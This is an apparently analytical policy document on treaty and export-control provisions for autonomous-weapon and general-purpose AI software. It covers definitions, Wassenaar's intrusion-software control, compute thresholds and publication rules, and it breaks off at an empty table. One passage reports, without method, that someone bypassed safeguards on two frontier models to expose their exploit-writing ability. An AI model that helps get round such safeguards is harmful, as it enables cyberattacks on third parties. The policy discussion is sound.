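# Treaty provisions to restrict dangerous AI software: copying, publication, hardware transfers and proliferation financing

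## What the proposal is and why software is hard to control

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering. UN News (2025) reported that states had still not agreed on a definition or rules. Government experts in Geneva have been working towards what Asia Times calls a possible negotiating mandate, and a decision on one is due in November 2026.

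Nonproliferation means preventing a technology from reaching more states or groups, whether or not those that already have it may keep it. Much of the public argument is instead about whether to ban these weapons. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2022) describes nonproliferation regimes as attempts to prevent access to the technology underlying a weapon.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated*, a short statement from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, proposes four treaty provisions. States would require safeguards that hinder the copying of software, identify classes of software that should not be publicly available, restrict the transfer of sophisticated hardware, and make it a crime to further proliferation, including by financing "critical materials". That phrase is best read as the physical inputs a restricted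 system needs, such as processors, sensors and production equipment.

GovAI concedes that no regime can prevent people from developing basic systems independently, and claims only that these measures would slow the spread of sophisticated ones. A draft treaty should be judged by that standard. If working swarm software turned up in a country that never developed any, that would be a sign that something had gone wrong, whereas an insurgent group building its own crude armed drone would not show that the treaty had failed.

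Robert Trager, a political scientist, makes a closely similar argument for accepting less than a ban. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, expects that some powerful states will not give up autonomous weapons or admit the invasive inspectors that a ban would need. He would therefore authorise a small number of states to develop the technology, which gives them a reason to police everyone else, and would offer security guarantees to the states that abstain. In his contribution to Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, he adds that major powers could sign the Biological Weapons Convention because they had nuclear weapons for the same purpose, while autonomous weapons may have no such substitute. The obvious objection is that states outside the privileged group have to accept a permanent disadvantage. GovAI answers that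 a prohibition could sit alongside the regime, as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons sits alongside nuclear nonproliferation.

Draft treaties on advanced general-purpose AI use similar tools. The main example is the draft international agreement published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence prematurely, so it would restrict large-scale AI training and the chips it requires for all parties. GovAI's regime, by contrast, could leave some states with the weapons.

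### What the software does

The software in an autonomous weapon navigates, recognises targets and, where several weapons act together, coordinates them. To navigate, it plans a route and follows it, without satellite signals if necessary. Scientific American describes munitions whose onboard sensors monitor optical, infrared or radio frequencies, and whose software recognises targets by comparing the readings with stored profiles of tanks, armoured vehicles, radar systems and people. To coordinate a group of drones, the software assigns search areas and targets among them. All this can run on board, so the weapon keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, which is a large part of its military appeal.

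Stolen software is less useful the more closely it is tailored to one machine. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* describes a hypothetical American fighter jet of 2050, the F-AI, with a "combat core" that manoeuvres, anticipates the enemy and fires. If its designers tuned the core to one aircraft's thrust, turn rates, flight controllers and missile ranges, a rival who copied all of its code might find it useless in a different aircraft. If they built it as a separable module, a thief could carry it out on a hard drive and use it elsewhere.

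A general-purpose AI model is not tied to a vehicle in this way. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, can run it on any sufficiently large set of suitable processors. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive, but running it takes specialised chips that cost far more than the drive. The obstacle for a thief is therefore computing hardware, whereas for the F-AI it is the fit between software and aircraft. This distinction is not absolute, because a drone's target recogniser usually consists of weights too, though far fewer of them, and runs on a small onboard processor that anyone can buy.

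### Why copies spread and stay spread

Good autonomy software takes data, specialists and long testing to develop, but it can be copied in minutes for almost no money. A country that buys ten tanks needs a factory to make an eleventh, whereas a country that receives one copy of a program can run it on as many suitable machines as it has. Theft is also hard to detect because the owner still has the original, so inspectors cannot look for a shortfall as they do with nuclear material. Nobody can recall a stolen program, and deleting one copy in front of witnesses does not prove that the holder has no others.

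The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who hold the software. Suppose that each of *N* holders has an independent chance *p* of losing control of it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the yearly risk is about 5 per cent with five holders and almost 40 per cent with fifty. With five holders, the risk reaches almost 40 per cent over ten years. The inputs are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them: one leak is enough for the software to spread, so a regime that restricts it delays that spread, and delays it longer when fewer people hold the code. Publication is the extreme case, since it makes everyone a holder at once.

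Trager draws the same lesson about timing. He writes that autonomy software "spreads easily through copying" and that once a capability has spread, it may be much harder to destroy than it would have been to withhold. He still thinks that regimes able to punish offenders can greatly reduce the spread of both software and hardware, but he offers little evidence for the claim about software, which a drafter has more reason to doubt.

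Copying software does not by itself give a group the skill to use it, which partly offsets the difficulty of controlling it. Chertoff (2018), in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, distinguishes explicit knowledge, such as a blueprint or source code, from tacit knowledge, which comes from experience working with a technology. His cases suggest that armed groups often have explicit knowledge but lack tacit knowledge. A Mexican cartel's drone carried its bomb on a string. The Islamic State's hackers bought tools on the dark web because they were bad at writing their own, and its chemical weapons drew on nearly two decades of work by Iraqi militants. These cases date from 2018 or earlier, and the skill gap may have narrowed since. They also concern only non-state groups, so they are weak evidence about states with their own arms industries.

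Chertoff also distinguishes two kinds of weapon that a careless definition would merge. Code inside a physical weapon spreads only if its makers share it or somebody captures the weapon and takes it apart. A purely digital weapon, such as a self-spreading program that picks its own targets, delivers a copy of itself to each victim, who can study it and pass it on. Chertoff therefore expects an export control on purely digital weapons to fail and would not include one.

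Much of the relevant software is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The main difference between a program that finds cyclists in a camera image and one that finds soldiers is the pictures used to train it. The National Interest warns that civilian and military AI work may look much alike from outside, with the same equipment and the same kind of staff. GIGA (2026), the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, goes further and argues that dual-use technology makes traditional arms control obsolete. This seems too strong as a general rule, because chemistry is also dual-use and the Chemical Weapons Convention handles it through lists of substances, thresholds and inspections. But thresholds are harder to write for software, which lacks comparable quantities to measure, so GIGA is partly right. Its argument is weakest for complete advanced weapons, whose developers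 still need test ranges, production facilities and sometimes unusual parts, all of which intelligence services can look for.

### How a treaty reaches a programmer or a bank

A treaty binds states, so a programmer in Ankara or a bank in Frankfurt cannot breach it. Each state therefore has to pass implementing legislation, the national law that makes its treaty obligations binding on people and companies. The usual model is Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state itself to do, to back this with criminal penalties, and to extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law without a further statute, but even there a prosecutor will struggle to convict anyone under an article that does not define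 an offence or set a sentence.

Export controls use a control list, which names the items that nobody may export without permission, and a licence, which grants that permission. Suppose a company wants to sell target-recognition software to a foreign customer. It finds the software on the list and applies to the national licensing authority. Officials ask who the buyer is, what the buyer wants it for and who else might end up with it. They then grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it. A company that exports a listed item without a licence commits an offence and can be prosecuted. For software, the law has to say expressly that "export" includes intangible transfer, such as emailing the code or giving someone abroad remote access to it, because no parcel crosses a border for customs officers to stop.

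National law forbids banks from providing funds or services for a prohibited acquisition, and financial supervisors require them to check their customers. Bank staff then refuse suspicious payments or report them to the authorities.

This chain can break without anyone obviously violating the treaty. A government may ratify and pass no law, or pass a law and hire nobody to apply it. Signs of a break are a statute book with no matching offence, or a licensing office that has never refused an application in a sector where the country exports a good deal. A draft that requires parties to report their statutes, licences and refusals at least makes these failures visible.

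States coordinate much of this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. According to Chertoff, participants write the agreed dual-use items into their national control lists, require licences for them, report certain transfers and refusals, and exchange information. The Arrangement is not a treaty. Its members decide by consensus, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Chertoff recommends adding military-grade autonomous weapons and their critical components, because the Arrangement already exists and a new regime would take years to negotiate. His argument assumes that few countries outside Wassenaar, or without matching controls, develop such weapons. That assumption was debatable in 2018 and is less plausible now. The National Interest reports that China, which is not a member, has shown uncrewed motherships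 that can launch drone swarms. A 2013 Wassenaar control on intrusion software also covered tools that defenders needed.

### Low-end and high-end weapons

*Sending Up a Flare*, a research brief by Leif Monnett, examines which kinds of autonomous weapon spread, to whom and how fast. Geneva Academy (2024) said when announcing the brief that international forums still under-address these questions. The answers differ so much between cheap and complex systems that a drafter needs separate terms for them. Here, a low-end system is one that a small group can assemble from commercial parts and freely available code. A high-end system needs purpose-built software, serious testing and usually an industrial supplier.

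The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence institute in London, uses a finer scale in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*. The "minimum viable product" tier covers homemade weapons, the "military off the shelf" tier covers weapons that anyone with enough money can buy, and the "boutique" tier covers very expensive systems that a few countries are developing against specific targets. RUSI considers proliferation itself inevitable. It rates the homemade tier as the most likely to spread and the least harmful per weapon, and the boutique tier as the least likely to spread and the most harmful per weapon.

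Most of the four instruments can do little about low-end systems. Safeguards against copying come too late for code that is already public; The National Interest notes that instructions for autonomous paintball turrets are online. A publication rule could withhold the next improvement but not the current state of the art. Hardware limits are hard to apply to parts that hobbyists buy in huge numbers. Criminal law does somewhat better, because an offence can depend on what the buyer intends rather than on how advanced the part is. RUSI warns that even simple systems cause trouble for Western militaries when an enemy uses many of them. Criminal law may work best against use on that scale, because somebody who orders five thousand flight controllers leaves invoices and bank transfers behind.

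The proposal suits high-end systems far better. Few organisations hold the software, so safeguards against copying can cover most of them. Trager argues that hardware on the scale of swarms requires the resources of larger actors, which gives licensing authorities and banks a manageable number of firms to watch. A ban on publication adds less here, because armed forces rarely publish their best code. It would mainly stop the publication of civilian research that a weapons programme could use. None of these instruments stops a rich state that writes its own software and makes its own chips.

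Weapons in the middle tier spread mostly because governments let firms sell them. Better code security doesn't stop a willing seller, but a licensing requirement can restrict sales if the exporting state applies it. Even then, these weapons are hard to control because their autonomy depends on software. A UN report placed the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in the Libyan conflict, but The National Interest notes that it remains unclear whether anyone had switched on its autonomous functions. A manufacturer could presumably export such a drone with those functions disabled and send them later as a software update. A treaty that covers the aircraft but not the update would leave the autonomous functions uncontrolled.

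The software that belongs in each tier also changes over time. RUSI expects proliferation risks to rise as the technology matures and is proven, and software that only a few armed forces can write today may be a student project years from now. General-purpose AI is spreading in the same way, as developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, with capabilities that only a few companies once had. A list of restricted software therefore needs a procedure for removing software that has become widely available, as well as for adding new entries.

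## Defining which software is restricted

The safeguards against copying, the publication rule and the criminal offences all depend on a restricted class, a legally defined category of software that people may not publish or transfer, or may transfer only with a licence. A licensing official and the programmer who wrote a file must both be able to tell whether it belongs to the class. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, lists three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments know whom to target, can control transfers, and can define the items. Governments got the definition badly wrong in a 2013 control on hacking tools, and drafters can learn a good deal from that mistake.

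### Five ways to draw the line

A definition by function describes what the software does, regardless of who wrote it or why. A useful model is 5A004.b, the US export-control entry for tools that break into phones and computers, which appears in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The entry covers items that both extract raw data from a device and get round its authentication. It excludes debuggers and tools that only jailbreak a phone, among other things. Requiring both functions keeps out many innocent products, and an official can check for them by reading or running the code. The trouble is dual use, since software that spots a person on video and flies a drone towards them suits a skier who wants to be filmed as well as an attacker. The wording of such an entry goes out of date slowly,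 but as the function becomes common, the entry comes to cover thousands of firms that its drafters never had in mind.

Alternatively, a drafter can restrict software that reaches a set score on a test. The entry might cover software that recognises camouflaged vehicles above a given accuracy, or that keeps twenty aircraft coordinated while an enemy jams their radios. A definition by measured capability separates high-end from low-end software more directly than any other, although it also covers an excellent civilian system that meets the threshold. It requires a standard test and somebody to run it. Developers have a reason to submit a version that scores just below the threshold, so officials need the version that customers receive and test images that the developer has not seen. The threshold also dates quickly, since an exceptional score can become ordinary within a year or two.

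Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Draft treaties on general-purpose AI rely on it because officials can check chips, electricity use and running times more easily than they can judge what a model might do. A compute threshold covers large models even if they are harmless and misses small models that are dangerous. It also becomes less effective each year as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

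The traditional test for arms is whether they were designed for a military purpose, and much of Wassenaar's Munitions List relies on it. The test rarely covers harmless products and goes out of date slowly. However, it misses civilian software that an army adapts, and a company can try to avoid it by describing its product in civilian terms from the start. Contracts, specifications, test reports and the labels on training data can provide evidence of a military purpose. Separate labels for T-72 and T-90 tanks, for example, strongly suggest one.

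A definition by intent restricts software according to what the recipient means to do with it. It is the basis of a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden end use. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprints a 2003 statement with two triggers, both limited to countries under an arms embargo. If the authorities tell an exporter that an unlisted item may be for a military end use, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require one. The statement suggests defining military end use as use together with an item on the exporting state's military list. That definition misses software used with cheap drones, because an ordinary commercial quadcopter is not on a military list, at least before someone modifies it to carry a bomb.

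Evidence of intent comes from end-user statements, company records and intelligence reports. When that evidence is thin, officials will sometimes refuse an honest customer. A test of intent hardly goes out of date, but it needs an identifiable recipient, so it is of little use for deciding what somebody may post on a public website. Under the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the parties do not have to prove intent. They presume that a developer who exceeds the draft's limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence.

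### Wassenaar's selection criteria

The Wassenaar Arrangement considers a dual-use item for its list if the item is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members then evaluate it against four criteria:

- whether it is available outside the participating states;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it;
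- whether another regime already controls it, in which case it should not normally qualify.

The document doesn't weight the criteria or set a pass mark, so members can list an item that does badly on one criterion. The Arrangement adds that members should not include general commercially applied materials or components in the stricter Sensitive List. A drafter could usefully copy that sentence, because most of the code in a small autonomous drone is general and commercial.

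### The 2013 control on intrusion software

This control began as a human-rights measure. The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents, and campaigners pressed the British government to restrict the trade. In 2013, Britain and France negotiated two additions to the dual-use list, one for "intrusion software" and one for systems that monitor internet traffic (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

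The wording first defined intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to escape monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or modify "the standard execution path" of a program so that the program ran instructions from outside. A note exempted debuggers, hypervisors and reverse-engineering tools. The wording then required licences for the systems (entry 4.A.5) and software (4.D.4) specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for the technology used to develop it (4.E.1.c), but not for intrusion software itself.

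The drafters apparently chose this roundabout structure so that security researchers could keep sending each other samples of malicious code. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended the text on this ground, arguing that it was aimed at the software that creates, delivers and instructs malware. According to Just Security, the drafters were trying to separate exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw, from complete surveillance systems, which take far more labour to build.

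The structure failed because both steps were too broad. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense at Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) showed that changing a program's execution path is an everyday technique. Microsoft's Detours library does it so that engineers can patch and monitor running software, and BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in the same way. Nothing in a program's code marks one path as standard. Which path is standard depends on what the program's developers expected it to do, so a definition that looked purely functional in fact depended on intent.

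The second step made the problem worse because the text controlled the automated tools that researchers now use to find flaws, some of which generate exploits to show which flaws are serious. A researcher might need a licence to send a colleague a program that shows how a malware sample works, but not to send the sample itself.

The harm became clear when the United States tried to turn the text into law. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed the rules in May 2015 and invited comments until July. Hinck reports that BIS said the rules would require licences for commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. Sending an exploit abroad or giving it to a foreign national could also require a licence. The proposal contained no exception for security research. According to Covington's *Cyber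 surveillance* (2018), industry feared the rules would affect even ordinary products such as self-updating antivirus programs. BIS issued 32 answers to frequently asked questions, which provoked more objections. It withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry that the United States would not implement the control and would seek to have it deleted.

The other members did not agree to delete it. A US delegation with added technical experts failed to secure narrower language in December 2016, then won exemptions a year later. The main exemption, quoted in The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017), lifts two of the technology controls in 4.E.1 for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", which the list now defines. According to Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017), a new note to 4.D.4 exempts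 software updates that operate only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, provided the update is not itself intrusion software or a tool for delivering it. Hinck also says that the 2017 meeting narrowed the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) does not list that change, so it may date from another meeting.

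The definition of intrusion software remained in place, and the dispute over it continued. Hinck points out that the exemptions protect two activities but leave it unclear how the control treats a legitimate security tool used for anything else. Microsoft called the definition the control's primary challenge and wanted members to replace or heavily modify it. The European Union had included the control in its list since 2015, so European exporters worked under wording that the United States had refused to apply.

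Bratus and colleagues proposed to define the class by exfiltration instead, meaning the secret transmission of data from a computer without informed permission from its user or administrator. This is much closer to the harm that campaigners cared about. It would still miss some surveillance, because a government that issues phones to its officials is the administrator of those phones and can give itself permission. But the method is right, because it bases the definition on a step that surveillance cannot do without, whereas the 2013 text described techniques that surveillance shares with antivirus software.

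### Whether military autonomy fits the criteria better

Chertoff argued in 2018 that the 2013 episode should not discourage regulation of dual-use code. He said the original wording failed three of the four criteria: the technology was widespread outside the member states, its availability made control ineffective, and the specification was unclear. He thought military autonomous weapons would do better on every criterion.

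Hinck's argument about foreign availability has weakened the most since he made it. It relied on the small number of states and specialists then working on such weapons. His own examples also weaken it slightly. He cites the Israeli Harpy and Harop, which loiter over an area and engage the targets they find, and notes that countries such as China and Azerbaijan have used them. Israel is outside Wassenaar, but Hinck says its law automatically adopts the Arrangement's controls. Controlling the same items as Wassenaar members therefore did not keep the weapons in Israel, because a government can always license a sale.

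Much of the underlying software is now free. ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source autopilots, fly a drone along a route. Anyone can download a detector from the YOLO family, which finds people and vehicles in video, and retrain it on other pictures. Researchers at Zhejiang University in China have released code that steers a group of small drones through a forest. Chertoff conceded in 2018 that all the components were available in shops or online. His point about tacit knowledge concerns skill, but the Wassenaar criterion covers only availability, so these components fail it. A restricted class might work for software that is harder to find, such as recognisers trained on infrared images of real military equipment, or coordination software that an army has tested under jamming.

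Whether governments can control exports depends on the same division. A defence ministry and its contractors can keep a tested swarm controller on a few networks, and a licensing office can deal with each foreign buyer, but neither is possible for a detector that students download every day.

Chertoff believed that careful drafting could produce a clear specification. He noted that diplomats in Geneva had stalled on a definition partly because some states feared that a broad one would restrict their own weapons programmes. An export control carries less of that risk because it restricts sales, not development, so he suggested covering nearly autonomous weapons as well. This would spare officials many arguments about how much human control is enough, but it would also mean more licence applications.

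On the last criterion he was mostly right. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers long-range uncrewed aircraft, but small drones usually fall below its range and payload limits. His case holds for complete weapons and for software built and tested for them, but not for general-purpose parts. An entry that covers those parts would repeat the mistake of 2013.

### Compute thresholds and the US control on model weights

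A large general-purpose model has no single function that a treaty could describe, so Scher and colleagues set limits on the number of operations used in training. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would reach the upper limit in about 23 days and the lower one in under six hours.

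The ban's threshold of 10^24 operations is lower than the training compute of some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight models, so nobody can withdraw them, and the draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on any further training of models that predate the agreement. Without this limit, a developer could keep improving a downloaded model in runs that each stayed just below 10^24.

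*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier draft treaty with the same ceiling of 10^24 operations and regulation from 10^21, but it defines an operation as a 32-bit one. Developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could claim that a huge training run contained hardly any operations as the treaty defines them. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

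In January 2025, BIS created US export control entry 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights. Exporting these weights to any destination required a licence, with exceptions for lower-risk cases. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling. The rule restricted where weights could go, but developers could still train models of any size and foreigners could still use American models over the internet.

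Open-weight models needed no licence, in line with a general exemption for published information. The exemption makes sense for an export office, which cannot control access to weights that are already public, but it also let developers avoid the licence requirement for foreign customers by publishing the weights. The MIRI ceiling doesn't have this loophole because it applies to the training run, before anyone decides whether to publish.

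A compute threshold also forces people to judge a model before it exists. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies to watch for certain foreign customers who rent computers to train a model that 4E091 would cover. The company has to estimate the size of a training run that has barely started, and a customer can split the run among several providers.

Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. A few days before, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The entry's wording is still a useful model, but anyone citing it as law would need to check the current regulations first.

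As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models. If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every *h* years, then after *t* years a run at the threshold *T* performs as well as a run of *T* × 2^(*t*/*h*) would have at the start. If *h* is one year, a legal run just under 10^24 matches an original run of 10^26 after about 6.6 years. If *h* is eight months, it takes about 4.4 years. To hold the permitted performance constant, the parties would have to halve the threshold every *h* years. After five yearly halvings, it would be about 3 × 10^22.

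Both drafts provide for this. Miotti states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time and provides for a review of the thresholds at least once a year. Scher and colleagues also restrict research into better algorithms, and allow monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. But each cut in the threshold brings it closer to what equipment that many people own can do. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about fifteen days. Enforcing the list of approved techniques would require inspectors who can recognise an unapproved one in somebody else's code.

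Compute is the wrong measure for autonomous weapons. Suppose a target recogniser needs 10^11 operations to process an image and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 images, 300 times over, would take 9 × 10^18 operations. The MIRI draft begins monitoring at more than a thousand times that amount, so the conclusion holds even if these illustrative figures are far too low. A single treaty covering both subjects will need two kinds of definition.

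### Drafting an entry for a drone module

Consider a software module that recognises targets and coordinates several small drones. A drafter who described it by function alone might write:

> Software that recognises selected objects in data from the sensors of uncrewed aircraft and, on that basis, divides tasks among two or more such aircraft.

This entry would cover the weapon, along with a large part of civilian robotics. A farmer's crop-spraying drones with ordinary fleet software fall under it, because their cameras find patches of weeds and the software sends aircraft to different parts of the field. A search-and-rescue swarm falls under it too, because its thermal cameras find people in the sea and the nearest drone flies over to drop a life jacket. A university simulator is also covered if its code can fly real aircraft. If it cannot, the entry leaves unclear whether simulated drones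 count.

Like the phone-cracking entry, the redraft lists several functions that must all be present. It also follows Bratus and colleagues in looking for the step that the harmful use requires, which here is attacking an object that no person has approved.

> Software specially designed or modified to do all of the following:
>
> a. recognise people, military vehicles, weapons or military installations in data from the sensors of uncrewed aircraft;
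>
> b. divide the recognised objects among two or more such aircraft; and
>
> c. command an aircraft to collide with such an object, fire at it or release a payload onto it, without a person's approval of that object.
>
> Note 1. Approval counts only if the user cannot switch off the requirement for it.
>
> Note 2. The entry does not cover simulation software that cannot send commands to a physical aircraft.
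>
> Note 3. If a supplier provides these functions separately for use together, the entry applies as if they formed one program.

The crop sprayer is now outside the entry, because paragraph (a) does not mention weeds. The rescue swarm is harder to exclude, because it recognises people, divides them among aircraft and drops things on them, and a latch that releases a life jacket will also release a grenade. An exemption for harmless payloads would be worthless, since the same software works whatever the latch is holding. Human approval does separate the cases. A rescue team can spare a few seconds to confirm each drop, so its supplier can build in a confirmation step and stay outside the entry. A supplier who insists on fully automatic drops would have to apply for a licence, which seems a tolerable burden.

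The simulator is exempt under Note 2 if it cannot control an aircraft. Many simulators run the same flight code as the real machine and communicate through a standard interface, so a competent buyer could quickly connect one to a drone. The official should therefore ask for the program and a list of its interfaces rather than rely on the word "simulator" in a brochure. For the whole entry, the best evidence is the recogniser's list of categories, the default settings and a trial run on recorded footage.

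Customers and suppliers can still get around the entry. A customer can buy the crop-spraying software without a licence and retrain it to recognise soldiers. The retrained version is on the list, but it may already be in a country that does not enforce the list. A supplier can also remove the approval requirement in a later update. The update needs its own licence, but officials may never hear of it. The treaty therefore needs a catch-all control based on intent alongside the list, covering civilian drones as well as items on a military list. The entry is probably failing if companies keep asking officials to confirm that products with functions (a) and (b), but not (c), are exempt, and investigators then find those products in the wreckage of armed drones.

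### Who updates the list, and how often

Drafters should compare a new entry with the existing lists before adding it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page has an edition with amendments from December 2025, and the radar section has long used "automatic target tracking" as a defined term. Using an established term that fits saves years of argument about a new one.

Wassenaar's consensus rule lets any member block a change at the annual plenary, and Russia, Ukraine and the United States are all members. Even an agreed change may take effect on different dates in different countries. The faulty intrusion-software text was only partially corrected after four years, although the United States wanted it removed for much of that time. A four-year delay would be a problem for a list of drone software and a worse one for a compute threshold. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year,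 the same threshold would allow sixteen times as much effective training by the end of the delay.

The AI drafts are meant to allow faster updates. Miotti has the parties meet at least once a year and foresees an international agency that would adjust the thresholds. Scher and colleagues give the detailed work to a technical body under an Executive Council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each can veto the body's decisions. Agreement is easier to reach with two vetoes than with forty-two, but other states may not accept a list that they cannot influence.

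The most workable arrangement is to put a short general definition in the treaty and the detailed entries in an annex. A technical committee would review the software entries every six months and the compute thresholds at least once a year. Its proposals would take effect after a fixed period unless, say, a third of the parties objected. The committee would also need a quick way to suspend an entry that turns out to cover ordinary work, so that the people affected don't have to wait four years for a correction.

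Entries can also carry an expiry date. Wassenaar members occasionally set one, and in 2017 they made an amended aerospace entry valid for two years. Expiry dates are attractive for software because an entry lapses once the capability has become common, unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. If renewal requires consensus, however, any single member can end a control by refusing to renew it. A treaty that uses expiry dates should therefore let a majority renew an entry.

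## Restricting publication and electronic transfer

Once a treaty defines a restricted class of software, the parties have to decide what people may do with it. Emailing the drone module described above to a customer abroad and posting it on a public website both give people abroad access to it, but they need different rules. An official can question the customer and refuse a licence. Somebody who posts the module doesn't know who will download it, so the official can judge only the software.

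### Sending software to a known recipient

Licensing offices can deal with an emailed file once the law counts it as an export. Remote access is harder to deal with, because a customer can use an AI model for months without receiving a copy.

The United States ran into this problem in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched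 the models off for everyone.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department was stretching its own rules. Those rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The department could reply that customers can distil a model, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay counters that people can also reverse-engineer a compiled program, yet the rules do not count giving one to a foreigner in the country as an export. The analogy is reasonable, although distillation is much easier to automate than most reverse engineering.

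A treaty can avoid this dispute by naming the acts it covers. Sending a copy should count as a transfer, and so should letting someone make a copy or run one on equipment they control. Letting users query a hosted model is a separate act, which the parties could leave unrestricted while limiting bulk querying. Hosted access is rarely an issue for drones, whose software runs on board. The parties should also be cautious about defining transfers by nationality, since many laboratories would have to deny some of their own staff access to the software.

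### Why export law leaves published software alone

Licensing is hard to apply to publication because a licensing office decides whether a particular buyer should have an item, and published material has no particular buyer. Governments also have reasons of principle for leaving published material alone, chiefly free speech and open science. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the American dual-use rule as it stood in August 2026, exempts unclassified software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which includes software posted on an open website. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) exempted public-domain information and basic scientific research from its technology controls, and a European Union note reproduced by EU Monitor exempts public-domain software from most categories of the EU list.

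The American exemption applies even before publication, covering algorithms and datasets that an author sends to foreign co-authors, editors or conference organisers with the intention of publishing them. A person could therefore send sensitive material to a colleague abroad and claim, truthfully or not, that they intend to publish it.

The rules for military items are a little stricter. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces a definition that includes public release "after approval" by the responsible government department. The definition also lists bookshops, libraries and conferences but not websites, an omission that has caused litigation.

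According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the American control on model weights exempts open-weight models because they cannot be contained after publication. That does not justify exempting the first release, which is the only moment when a control could work.

A treaty would therefore have to take the restricted class out of the exemption. American law already does this for two kinds of software. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets certain conditions, and an older version of the rule, in a copy on the legal database Casemine, authorised exports of public encryption source code as long as the exporter notified the government. The other exception covers files for making guns that somebody posts on the internet "ready for insertion into a computer numerically controlled machine tool" or a 3D printer.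 The gun rule is the better model, because it covers a file that does something dangerous and leaves discussion of the subject alone. A treaty clause on the same lines might read:

> 1. No one may make software in the restricted class available to the public without a licence. Software is available to the public if people the supplier has not individually identified can obtain a copy.
>
> 2. No one may send a copy of software in the restricted class to a person in another state, or enable that person to make or run a copy, without a licence.
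>
> 3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to a description, a mathematical result or a fragment of code that cannot perform the listed functions.

Paragraph 1 applies according to who can get the file, regardless of the terms attached to it. Under the American wording, a developer who lets anyone download a model but forbids them to pass it on has arguably not published it. Paragraph 3 protects scientific papers, so restricted software can still spread through published descriptions. This problem will get worse because AI coding tools can increasingly turn a detailed description into a working program.

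### From voluntary review to prohibition

A licence is only one of the possible controls. The table runs from the mildest to the strictest, and its time limits are suggestions.

| Measure | Who decides | By when | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
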